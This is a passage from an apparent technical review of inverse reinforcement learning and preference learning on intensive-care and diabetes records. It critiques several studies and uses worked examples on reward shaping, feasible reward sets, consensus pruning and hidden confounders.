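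Matching 99.7% of ventilator decisions is also easier than it sounds. The test admissions contain about 150,000 ten-minute steps, or more than 1,000 per admission. If a patient comes off the ventilator once and stays off, a rule that always keeps the current setting is wrong at only one of those steps. Sedation decisions are harder to match, and one of the random sets of weights did as well on them as the learned weights.

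The study's main clinical conclusion is that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to oxygenation. It bases this partly on the learned policy's reliance on age, heart rate and respiratory rate above other features. However, these were also the top three features under equal weights, so the ranking does not depend on the learned reward. The ranking also doesn't show what clinicians are trying to achieve, because the top feature is age, which they cannot change.

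The other argument rests on the weights themselves, which are hard to compare because they apply to different things. A heart rate well inside the normal range adds 0.26 more to the reward at every ten-minute step than one far outside it, while coming off the ventilator adds 0.18 once.

The learned policy also matched clinicians' decisions least often when treatment had gone well. Yu, Liu and Zhao classed an admission as "expert" if the patient needed only one intubation and passed the tests of breathing without support. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in these admissions, compared with 63.4% in those with repeated intubation. They suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. Another explanation is that the groups differ in how sick the patients were, since admissions were classed by how the patient did.

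### A reward that a doctor can check

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) showed their learned reward to a practising intensivist, which the ventilator study did not do. They studied the treatment of low blood pressure in 16,502 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, with a decision every 30 minutes among 25 combinations of vasopressors and fluids. The data included 18 clinical measurements and, for each one, a flag recording whether staff had taken a new reading in the last half-hour.

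They used the offline version of adversarial IRL described earlier, which starts from an imitation of the clinicians and simulates patients from similar recorded cases. The reward for a step has two parts:

$$r(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The first part, $g$, measures how good the patient's state is. The two $h$ terms help the program account for how patients' states change. Over a whole stay they cancel except at the beginning and end, so if $h$ is zero at the end, they don't affect which policy is best. The researchers can therefore put $g$ into a readable form and leave the rest to $h$.

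The researchers worked with clinicians to choose five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and lactate. Intensivists had told them that they think in ranges, seeing a blood pressure as either acceptable or concerning, so the researchers divided each measurement into low, medium and high. This gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, each with its own reward. The program learned both the rewards and the boundaries between the ranges. Because it was penalized for using many non-zero rewards, only about 73 combinations ended up with one.

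| Policy | Recorded decisions matched |
|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians (the starting point) | 73.7% |
| IRL with an unrestricted reward | 71.1% |
| IRL with the readable reward | 64.4% |

Inferring a reward therefore led to a loss of less than three percentage points, and making it readable led to a further loss of almost seven. When a policy's dose differed from the clinician's, it was usually a neighbouring dose. The largest errors came at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five measurements are too few to explain what clinicians did.

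The intensivist accepted most of the learned reward at the two extremes of its scale. The reward was high for good blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed are the aims of these treatments, and the learned boundary for low urine output matched his own. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He was less convinced by the middle of the scale, where the reward sometimes penalized a poor creatinine level more than poor blood pressure, although vasopressors and fluids do little for creatinine.

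His doubts are consistent with what happened when the researchers repeated the training. The combinations with extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of those in the middle changed. The records seem to be enough to establish that low blood pressure with little urine is bad, which was already undisputed, but not to settle the less obvious comparisons. One doctor's approval is also limited evidence, especially because clinicians had helped choose the five measurements.

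A more basic limitation is that $g$ depends only on the five measurements, so the readable reward cannot reveal the unspoken goal in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's own example, keeping the vasopressor dose low.

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2022) later tried to make rewards readable by using generalized additive models in *Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*. Each feature in such a model adds its own amount to the total, so a doctor can look at one curve for lactate and another for blood pressure. The researchers explained clinicians' actions through the outcomes that would follow from them, and their model did better than the alternatives in a simulation and on hospital data. The curves are easier to read than 243 combinations, but a basic additive model can't express that high lactate is more worrying when blood pressure is also low.

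### Heparin without a predefined goal

In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) used a neural network to learn the whole reward, giving up readability. They studied heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. Clinicians monitor it with the aPTT test, which measures how many seconds the blood takes to clot. The data came from adults in MIMIC-III who each had 7 to 72 hours of records. Lim and Lee divided the records into hourly steps and used six dose levels.

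The method simulates patients with an ensemble of five neural networks. The reward network learns to assign high total reward to the clinicians' trajectories and low total reward to simulated ones, while the policy learns to increase the current reward. Like other pessimistic methods, this method lowers the estimated value of treatments that appear in the simulation but not in the records.

The policy's total under the learned reward rose during training, but this shows only that the optimization worked. A more useful test was a separate reward, which is close to +1 when aPTT, a measure of clotting time, is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 outside that range. The policy improved on this measure too, even though its state didn't include aPTT, which is a point in the method's favour. But it is strange to dose heparin without using aPTT or the previous dose, because they are two of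 the first things a clinician would check.

Lim and Lee then trained another policy directly on the aPTT reward. The two policies scored about the same under the learned reward, so Lim and Lee conclude that aPTT strongly influences how clinicians dose heparin. This is plausible, since clinicians use the test to adjust the dose. But the scores would also be similar if the learned reward barely distinguished one reasonable policy from another.

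More data did not always help. The policy's score rose from 11.7 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then fell to 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest that the additional records varied in quality. But they give only one score for each size, so some of the pattern may be chance variation between training runs.

### Ranking good and bad decisions

Most clinical IRL assumes that the recorded decisions were close to optimal. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* adds that clinicians' behaviour must reflect a coherent reward and that the records must cover enough of their decisions. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the decisions were close to optimal.

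A rule written with clinical experts was first used to flag poor decisions. In one of the two versions for sepsis, a decision loses a point for each of three bad signs at the next step: a higher SOFA score, a lactate level that is rising and above 2, and a mean blood pressure that is falling and below 65. The rule flags decisions that score below the average for similar patients. For type 2 diabetes, it flags a decision if fasting blood sugar and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over several months) both rise.

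Next, the researchers trained three policies. The bad policy imitates the flagged decisions, the good policy imitates the rest while avoiding the flagged ones, and the third chooses between these two at random. They applied all three to the same recorded patient states and trained a reward function to give the good policy the highest total reward and the bad policy the lowest. This method needs no simulator, but it also means that a patient's course is the same under all three policies, even when they choose different treatments.

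The sepsis data covered 12,305 patients from MIMIC-IV, with four-hour steps and 25 treatment combinations. The diabetes data covered 1,601 patients from a hospital in Singapore, with one decision per visit and 20 combinations of insulin and tablets.

| | Clinicians | Best competing method | Policy from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mortality, sepsis | 21.4% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Estimated share with HbA1c of 7% or more, diabetes | 73.6% | 66.4% | 58.2% |

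These estimates rest on a small part of the data. The learned policies often differ from what clinicians did, so only some of the recorded decisions provide much information about how the policies would perform. Perera and colleagues put the effective number at 860 out of 37,915 for sepsis and 302 out of 5,452 for diabetes.

The sepsis reward was higher for patients who survived, although the researchers had not trained it on deaths. The ranking rule uses organ failure, lactate and blood pressure, which are all related to survival, so this result is not very surprising. It is unclear how far the reward represents clinicians' goals, because the ranking comes from the rule and not from clinicians comparing patients. The rule also rates a decision by what happened next, so it can flag sensible treatment as poor when the patient was going to get worse anyway.

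Diabetes is one of the few problems outside intensive care that researchers have studied with IRL. According to Chadi and Mousannif, Li and Burdick used IRL to assess people operating surgical robots as they tied knots, passed needles and stitched. In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) applied it to patients instead of clinicians to learn their preferences about remote outpatient appointments.

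### How much depends on the features and the time step

The hospital studies found similar broad goals: stable vital signs, adequate blood pressure and urine output, and clotting times in the target range. Clinicians could have listed these without IRL, and hand-written rewards already include many of them. Hand-written rewards lack a good reason for choosing one set of weights over another, but the weights that IRL learns depend heavily on choices the researchers made beforehand.

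Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, show the effect of choosing different features. They studied 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, with hourly steps and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. An analysis based on small decision trees identified blood oxygen and prothrombin time, another clotting test, as the strongest predictors of death. They then built seven rewards from changes in these and other indicators, learned the weights with Bayesian IRL and estimated the mortality under each resulting policy. (Quick SOFA is a shorter bedside version of the SOFA score.)

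| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen, prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood oxygen, prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen, prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| *Clinicians' own treatment* | 14.5% |

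The best and worst rewards differ by 5.9 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the best reward and the clinicians. Adding the two SOFA scores to the best reward made the estimate slightly worse, although the method could have given them weights close to zero. This can happen because IRL chooses weights that explain clinicians' decisions, which may not be the weights that save the most lives.

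The sepsis studies' treatment recommendations also conflict. Yu and Huang's policies generally recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave, while Perera and colleagues' policies recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Both studies used sepsis patients from the same Boston hospital, though partly from different years.

Much of IRL's agreement with clinicians may have little to do with the patient's condition. Benac and colleagues (2026) returned to low blood pressure, this time in MIMIC-IV, with an hourly choice of no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids or both. Conventional IRL matched 63.2% of decisions when it had 14 clinical variables and the time since the start of the record, and 54.8% when it had only the time. The researchers treat the remaining mismatch as a possible sign that clinicians knew things missing from the records.

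The studies also differ in how often they assume that a clinician makes a decision, and in what their rewards can depend on.

| Problem | Time step | Treatment options | What the reward could depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator and propofol (2019) | 10 minutes | 8 | Seven predefined components |
| Low blood pressure (2020) | 30 minutes | 25 | Five measurements in three ranges |
| Sepsis (2023) | 1 hour | 25 | Changes in two to six indicators |
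| Heparin (2024) | 1 hour | 6 | Patient measurements except aPTT, and the dose |
| Sepsis (2025) | 4 hours | 25 | 48 features and the treatment |
| Diabetes (2025) | One visit | 20 | 21 features and the treatment |
| Low blood pressure (2026) | 1 hour | 4 | Up to 14 measurements, time and the treatment |

With a very short time step, most of the actions in the data are doing nothing. At ten-minute steps, an hour in which nobody touches the ventilator becomes six decisions to leave the patient on it. The Bayesian likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all six, so they count as six pieces of evidence about what the clinician wanted, even though the clinician may have made only one decision or none. Short steps also require estimating many values that nobody measured. Staff may measure arterial pH only once in several hours, so Yu, Liu and Zhao filled in the values between readings with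 a fitted curve.

Long time steps make it harder to tell what a clinician was responding to. Within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can fall, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The average for that step may look normal, which makes the drug appear unnecessary. IRL might then produce a reward function that favors giving vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

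The time step also changes the meaning of the discount factor. At 0.95 per step, a reward loses half its weight after about 13.5 steps, which is a little over two hours with ten-minute steps but more than two days with four-hour steps. Studies that use the same discount factor can therefore imply very different levels of patience in clinicians. Researchers could measure how much this matters by analysing the same patients at two time steps, with the discount factor adjusted to give the same half-life in hours, and comparing the learned weights.

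## When do treatment records fail to reveal what clinicians want?

Suppose again that clinicians gave a vasopressor in 80% of low-pressure states. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from that percentage, but a very different reward may fit it equally well. Some of the untreated patients may have received poor care, or their doctors may have had a good reason that nobody recorded. More records of the same kind would show the same 80%, so they would not resolve these uncertainties. Researchers have a partial remedy for each problem, but each requires an assumption that they cannot confirm from the records.

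### Different rewards, same decisions

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. If clinicians choose according to a Boltzmann distribution, we cannot recover the scale from the records either, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every treatment probability the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. The unknown scale makes comparisons between hospitals risky. If the learned weights at one hospital are twice as large as at another, its doctors may care more about the outcome, or they may choose more consistently.

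Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how trajectories rank if they all have the same length or never end, but it can if they end at different times, as hospital stays do. In the earlier NEWS2 example, a survivor scored −5.4 over eighteen steps and a patient who died after four steps scored −4.2. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes these totals to 12.6 and −0.2, so the survivor now scores higher.

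*Potential-based shaping* is harder to notice. It takes any number $\Phi(s)$ for each patient state, called the potential, and replaces the reward $r$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$ with $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Treatment cannot change the state a patient starts in, so the starting state's potential is the same under every policy. The final state's potential disappears if the potential is zero once the stay is over, or if the process never ends. Every policy's value then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The two $h$ terms in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward for low blood pressure work this way.

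Shaping also explains why setting the reward for untreated low pressure to −3 or −5 in the vasopressor example led to opposite conclusions about whether clinicians dislike the drug. A potential of 7.24 for normal pressure and 11.05 for low pressure turns the first reward function into the second. For example, an untreated patient with low pressure has a 40% chance of normal pressure at the next step, so shaping adds an average of 0.95 × (0.4 × 7.24 + 0.6 × 11.05) − 11.05, or −2, which changes the reward from −3 to −5.

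| Pressure and treatment | First reward | Average added term | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no vasopressor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, no vasopressor | −3.00 | −2.00 | −5.00 |
| Low, vasopressor | −2.43 | −3.09 | −5.51 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) The two options for low pressure have changed places, but both rewards still lead to treatment in 80% of cases.

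Van der Laan and colleagues note that if the discount factor, transition model and temperature are fixed, all the rewards that reproduce the clinicians' behaviour are shaped versions of one another. One of them is just the logarithm of the treatment probabilities, which fits perfectly but contains no information beyond the clinicians' habits. In the example, this reward is −0.22 for giving the vasopressor and −1.61 for withholding it.

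A researcher can still estimate which of two policies is better by the clinicians' own standards without deciding which reward in the family is the true one. Shaping shifts the value of every policy equally, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward in the family. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this, but only for the discount factor and transition model that apply to the original behaviour. The two anchors gave different advice because the better vasopressor changed how patients respond, and so changed the transition model.

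Choosing a single reward requires a *normalisation*. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The anchor action is the special case in which that policy always picks the same treatment. The fixed values must come from outside the treatment records, for instance from a separate dataset that includes measured rewards.

### Keeping every reward that fits

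Another response is to describe every reward under which the observed policy is optimal, called the *feasible reward set*, instead of choosing one. Earlier definitions required the policy to be optimal in every possible state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that the policy earn the highest expected return for the patients who actually arrive, so a doctor's choices in states that never come up don't matter. This suits hospital records, which contain no such choices.

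An invented case with a single decision shows how gaps in the records affect which reward functions fit them. Recovery is worth 10 points, and giving the drug subtracts $c$ points. The drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%. Treating is worth $7-c$ points on average and not treating is worth 4, so always treating is optimal for any $c$ up to 3.

If everyone in the records received the drug, the recovery rate without it could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the answer depends on how cautious the analyst wants to be.

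| Recovery without the drug | Costs under which treating is best |
|---|---|
| Known to be 40% | 3 or less |
| Unknown, and treating must be best at every possible rate | −3 or less |
| Unknown, and treating must be best at one possible rate or more | 7 or less |

Lazzati and colleagues call the set in the second row the *sub-feasible set* and the set in the third row the *super-feasible set*, and they prove that these are the tightest bounds on the true set that the available data can give. Missing coverage therefore enlarges the set of rewards that an analyst can't rule out, here from costs of up to 3 to costs of up to 7. It also shrinks the set that certainly fits, here to costs of up to −3. A cost of −3 is a bonus of 3 points for giving the drug, so the only rewards certain to fit are ones that give the doctor a bonus for prescribing.

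Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data come only from an expert who always chooses the same action in the same state, any reward function guaranteed to fit must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. Such a function can't represent a treatment that is unpleasant or harmful at first but worth it for what follows, as much of intensive care is. It mostly restates what the expert did, which brings IRL close to imitation.

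Data on the alternatives solve this problem, at least in theory. If the analyst knows what happens after an action the expert avoided, and its effect differs from that of the expert's choice, then some rewards that are certain to fit the expert's behavior can give the avoided action the higher immediate reward. Hospitals have such data wherever doctors treat patients who seem similar differently, but the comparison is fair only if the patients really were similar.

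The same researchers' algorithm, PIRLO, allows for uncertainty in the estimated transition model and sorts candidate rewards into those that almost certainly fit, those that almost certainly do not, and those that cannot be classified from the data. A hospital could use this to check a hand-written reward before training anything on it. So far the researchers have run PIRLO on highway driving data. It needs a finite table of states, so someone would first have to reduce 47 clinical features to a manageable number of categories. Many rewards would probably remain unclassified, since equal weights matched clinicians' ventilator and sedation decisions almost as well as learned ones.

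### Removing the decisions that differ from the consensus

The feasible set assumes that the clinicians were right. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to find the cases where they were not. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states for each disease. The method has three steps:

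1. Fit a reward to all the trajectories with maximum entropy IRL.
2. Score each trajectory by how far its treatments fall short of those the fitted reward recommends, and drop the worst-scoring share, usually half.
3. Fit a new reward to the remaining trajectories.

For each step of a stay, the score compares the reward expected in the next state under the clinician's treatment, $r_{\text{sel}}$, with the reward expected under the recommended one, $r_{\text{opt}}$. The published formula is a geometric mean of exponentials, which simplifies to

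$$C = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)\big]\Big).$$

A trajectory that always matches the recommendation scores 1, and larger shortfalls bring the score towards 0. Because the score uses only the next state, a treatment that takes longer to work can look like a mistake. Averaging also hides isolated errors. One serious mistake that loses 1 point in a 40-step stay lowers the average by 0.025, while a trivial shortfall of 0.05 at every step lowers it by 0.05.

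The approach works only if agreement with other clinicians is a sign of good care. Bovenzi and colleagues checked whether the dropped trajectories were related to death in hospital, and found no relation for either hypotension (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). They argue that death is a crude measure and that patients start out with different degrees of illness. This is fair, since the test did not adjust for severity and could have missed a real effect, but the method still lacks outside evidence that the dropped decisions were bad. The dropped trajectories tended to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards come from the same kind of model used to select what to drop.

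The highest-rated states under the new reward also raise doubts. In the 25 best-rated sepsis states, patients were breathing 97% oxygen on average before pruning and 100% afterwards. Room air is 21% oxygen, and people who need pure oxygen are usually very ill. Data processing may explain these figures, but clinicians are unlikely to be aiming for such states. Before pruning, the worst-rated hypotension states had a mean respiratory rate of 38 breaths a minute and a standard deviation of 56. Because respiratory rate can't be negative, at least one of the 25 states must have averaged over 100, which is almost certainly a recording error.

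Bovenzi and colleagues report that the benefits of pruning hold for different cut-offs. However, their hypotension results contradict this at a cut-off of 20%, which appears to mean keeping one trajectory in five. The average heart rate in the best-rated states rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute, and lactate and creatinine also moved away from normal.

Consensus is most dangerous as a standard when most clinicians make the same mistake. Festor and colleagues' experts considered it hazardous to leave very low blood pressure largely untreated, but clinicians did so more than half the time. If the experts are right, pruning could drop the doctors who treated these patients and keep the ones who did not. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate first model can remove the wrong trajectories. They suggest fitting it several times from different starting points and dropping only trajectories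 that score badly every time. This would protect against a bad fit caused by an unlucky starting point, but not against a mistake that most clinicians share.

The same assumption affects their findings about inequality. For hypotension, the gap between actual and consensus treatment was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). (The paper's introduction attributes this result to sepsis, but its results and discussion attribute it to hypotension.) Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment, which may be true and would agree with other research on unequal care. But 86% of the hypotension patients were White, so the consensus mostly describes how doctors treat White patients. Some departures from it may be appropriate because patients' conditions differ.

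### Modelling the mistakes

Researchers can try to explain mistakes instead of dropping them. Models of *bounded rationality* describe people who pursue a goal with limited attention or information, or with biased beliefs. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) shows why this matters with two simulated doctors who decide whether a patient is ill. Half of the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. The doctors lose 1 point for each test, gain 10 for a correct diagnosis and lose 36 for a wrong one.

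A doctor who reasons well waits for three positive tests in a row, when the chance of illness is 93%. Both simulated doctors stop after two, when the chance is only 84%. One overreacts, believing the tests are more informative than they are, while the other interprets them correctly but will decide on weaker evidence.

Conventional Bayesian IRL could not distinguish these two doctors. Its estimates of how heavily each one weighs a wrong diagnosis against a correct one were −2.70 and −2.60, with margins of about 0.3, but the true ratio was −3.60 for both. The estimates made both doctors appear less worried about wrong diagnoses than they were, when they actually had the right goal but pursued it badly. A hospital trying to improve their diagnoses would need to know which problem each doctor has, because the first needs to learn how accurate the tests are and the second needs to wait for more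 evidence.

Jarrett and colleagues separated doctors' goals from their reasoning by fixing the reward and inferring how the doctors reasoned. They estimated how consistently a doctor picks the better action, how far the doctor's beliefs lean towards a good outcome, and how readily the doctor updates those beliefs. They applied this method to records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors decided every six months whether to order an MRI scan. On a scale where 0 means neutral beliefs, optimism was 0.26 for all patients together but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for carriers of a genetic risk factor. The researchers note that this caution is consistent with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

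These numbers depend on a reward that the researchers made up, which subtracts 1 point for a scan and adds 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. A different reward could make the same doctors look more or less optimistic. Jarrett and colleagues cite a "no free lunch" result that nothing useful about a person's goals or reasoning can be inferred from behaviour without any assumptions. An unusual decision can always come from an unusual goal pursued well or an ordinary goal pursued badly. Their method is therefore useful for auditing doctors against an agreed goal, but it cannot supply the missing reward function.

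### Learning from several imperfect clinicians

Mistakes can even help if the analyst knows roughly how large they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding imperfect experts can make the feasible reward set much smaller, but it still assumes that one expert is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each expert, they take an upper limit, $\epsilon$, on how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return. They keep only the rewards under which every expert stays within that expert's limit.

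In the single-decision example, the doctor who always treats is optimal for any drug cost up to 3, which leaves a wide range. Suppose a second doctor never treats and loses at most 1 point compared with the best choice. Treating is worth $7-c$ and not treating is worth 4, so $7-c$ can be at most 5, and the drug cost must be at least 2. Together, the two doctors' choices narrow the cost to between 2 and 3, even though one of them may be making the wrong choice every time.

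Kim and colleagues prove that adding experts never enlarges the set. They also show that the set can come arbitrarily close to the right answer without any near-optimal expert, as long as the experts' behaviour is varied enough to rule out every wrong reward. In some of the same situations, maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the experts stay wrong by a fixed amount. They tested their approach on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, so nobody yet knows how well it would work with hospital records.

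The limits would be hard to find in a hospital. If the drug's true penalty is 1 point, the doctor who never treats loses 2 points per patient, so a stated limit of 1 excludes the true reward. Setting a very generous limit avoids this but rules out almost nothing. Patients' outcomes are a poor guide to the right number because some doctors see much sicker patients than others. The method also assumes that all the doctors share one true reward. If one doctor avoids vasopressors out of greater concern about side effects, the doctors disagree about goals, and treating this as an error would bias the result towards whoever has the stricter limit.

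### A reason that nobody recorded

A decision that looks like a mistake may be correct because the doctor used information missing from the records. Benac and colleagues give an example with two treatments. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include blood pressure.

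In the records, otherwise identical patients receive B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. Conventional IRL assigns B a reward $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) higher than A's at temperature 1, and treats a quarter of the decisions as errors. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone B, which is wrong for every patient with low blood pressure. Pruning the trajectories furthest from the consensus makes matters worse, because it removes those of the patients who correctly received A.

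Blood pressure is a *hidden confounder* here, meaning an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, so it can also bias the transition model. Suppose that 60% of patients with low pressure and 90% of the others recover when given the right treatment. The recorded recovery rates are then 60% with A and 90% with B. A program that compares these rates will estimate that switching from A to B raises a patient's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, even though B is the worse choice for everyone who received A.

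When doctors' decisions look suboptimal, the records can't show whether the doctors made errors or the data is missing information. Which explanation an analyst accepts depends on whether they trust the data collection or the doctors. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing to make the doctors' decisions look optimal.

### The smallest correction that explains the decisions

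Their method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, has two phases. The first fits one reward, $\bar r$, to all patients using only the recorded data. The second freezes that reward and gives each patient $n$ a personal correction:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state and $a$ is the treatment. The points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are reference states spread over the data, and $\kappa$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a reference state and close to 0 when it is far away. So $z_{n,k,a}$ makes treatment $a$ more or less attractive for this patient in states near $\mu_k$. In the example with A and B, a patient who received A needs a correction of at least 1.10 in favour of A for A to look like the better choice.

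The program looks for the smallest corrections that explain the decisions, where the size for one patient is the sum of the absolute values of all the $z_{n,k,a}$. It counts each correction once per patient, even if the hidden fact behind it affects twenty decisions. Another penalty keeps the model's predictions without corrections close to those of the first phase. Otherwise the program could improve its fit by changing the shared part, and the corrections would no longer measure what is missing.

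Benac and colleagues first tested this on simulated navigation tasks in which they knew what was hidden. When one hidden fact determined the route, the average correction was 1.2 with one choice to make and 1.1 with two choices. When two independent facts determined the route, the correction rose to 2.7.

They then used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, with 500 simulated patients and a monthly decision about chemotherapy for up to 30 months. The simulator tracks the drug concentration and three types of tumour tissue: growing, dormant and damaged. The researchers hid different parts of this information from the program. They then applied the method to the intensive-care records on low blood pressure described earlier, which cover 1,684 admissions and about 100,000 hourly steps.

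| What the program could see | Decisions matched, shared reward only | Decisions matched, with corrections | Average size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tumour simulator* | | | |
| Everything except dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Dormant tissue, damaged tissue and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| *Intensive care* | | | |
| All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
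| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simulator, the correction grows as the researchers hide more information. In intensive care, it barely changes when they add variables only weakly related to treatment, and it falls by more than half when they add the rest. The size of the correction therefore seems to depend on information that matters for the decisions, not just on the number of columns in the dataset. The figures for the two settings cannot be compared, because the intensive-care model has three times as many reference points and twice as many treatment options.

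The match of about 90% is much less informative than the size. The program fits each patient's corrections to that patient's own decisions, so the match is measured on the same decisions used for fitting. It has 120 adjustable numbers per admission (30 reference points for each of 4 treatments) to fit about 59 decisions, although the penalty keeps most of those numbers small. It matches about 90% of the decisions even when time is its only input. Benac and colleagues compare this favourably with the 50–60% that earlier methods achieved on the same task, but it is much harder to predict decisions that weren't used for fitting.

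The corrections also cannot recover information missing from the records. In the example, the program learns that A suits a certain patient better than the shared reward implies, but not that the patient had low blood pressure. An allergy, a family's wishes or a doctor's habit could produce the same correction. A new patient has no recorded decisions from which to calculate a correction, so the program uses the shared reward and recommends B.

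The size is the smallest amount of information that would have to be missing if the doctors treated almost optimally, so errors and disagreements between doctors also increase it. In the simulator the researchers know what they hid, but for the intensive-care patients nobody knows how much of the 5.63 comes from unrecorded bedside observations and how much from inconsistent care. Some of the information may be in the chart but not in the current state, such as earlier doses that influenced a decision.

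Benac and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide how far to trust a dataset. A large correction is a reason to collect better data, or to use methods designed for hidden confounding, before training a policy or estimating how well one would perform. A hospital could also pick out the charts with the largest corrections and ask the doctors what they knew at the time. In the simulator, the corrections were concentrated in the months when the shared reward predicted treatment badly.

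## How does preference learning work, and why does it usually need live interaction?

Preference learning uses clinicians' comparisons of patients' clinical courses, so it does not need to assume how good the recorded treatment was. It needs a rule for turning these comparisons into numbers, and usually a way to produce new courses for clinicians to judge.

### From a comparison to a reward

Clinicians don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the method works with probabilities. Most researchers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of preferring trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ equals the difference between their returns:

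$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2).$$

Solving for $P$ gives

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{G(\tau_1)}}{e^{G(\tau_1)}+e^{G(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}} .$$

If two courses of treatment have returns of 3 and 2, the odds that the clinician prefers the first are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives 95%. This is the Boltzmann formula from Bayesian IRL, applied to whole courses instead of single treatments.

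The program then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. Writing $\tau^+$ for the preferred course in each pair and $\tau^-$ for the other, it minimises

$$L(r)=-\sum \ln P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-).$$

If the first course has a return of 3 and the second has a return of 2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the clinician preferred the first and 1.31 when the clinician preferred the second. Computing the loss doesn't require a transition model or a search for an optimal policy, so fitting a reward to comparisons is much easier than fitting one to treatment decisions.

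In an invented example of learning from one answer, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, low blood pressure and vasopressor use, and both weights start at 0. The patient the clinician preferred had low pressure for 2 steps and a vasopressor for 4, while the other patient had low pressure for 6 and a vasopressor for 1. The program subtracts the second patient's counts from the first's, which gives (−4, +3). It multiplies this difference by a step size of 0.1 and by 0.5, the probability it had given to the answer the clinician did not choose, and adds the result to the weights. The weights become −0.20 and +0.15, and the predicted probability of the clinician's answer rises from 50% to 78%.

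The penalty for low blood pressure makes sense, but the bonus for vasopressors is there only because the preferred patient happened to receive more of them. To correct it, the program needs comparisons between patients with similar blood pressure but different amounts of vasopressors.

### The online loop

The standard way of using such comparisons comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games with three processes that run at the same time:

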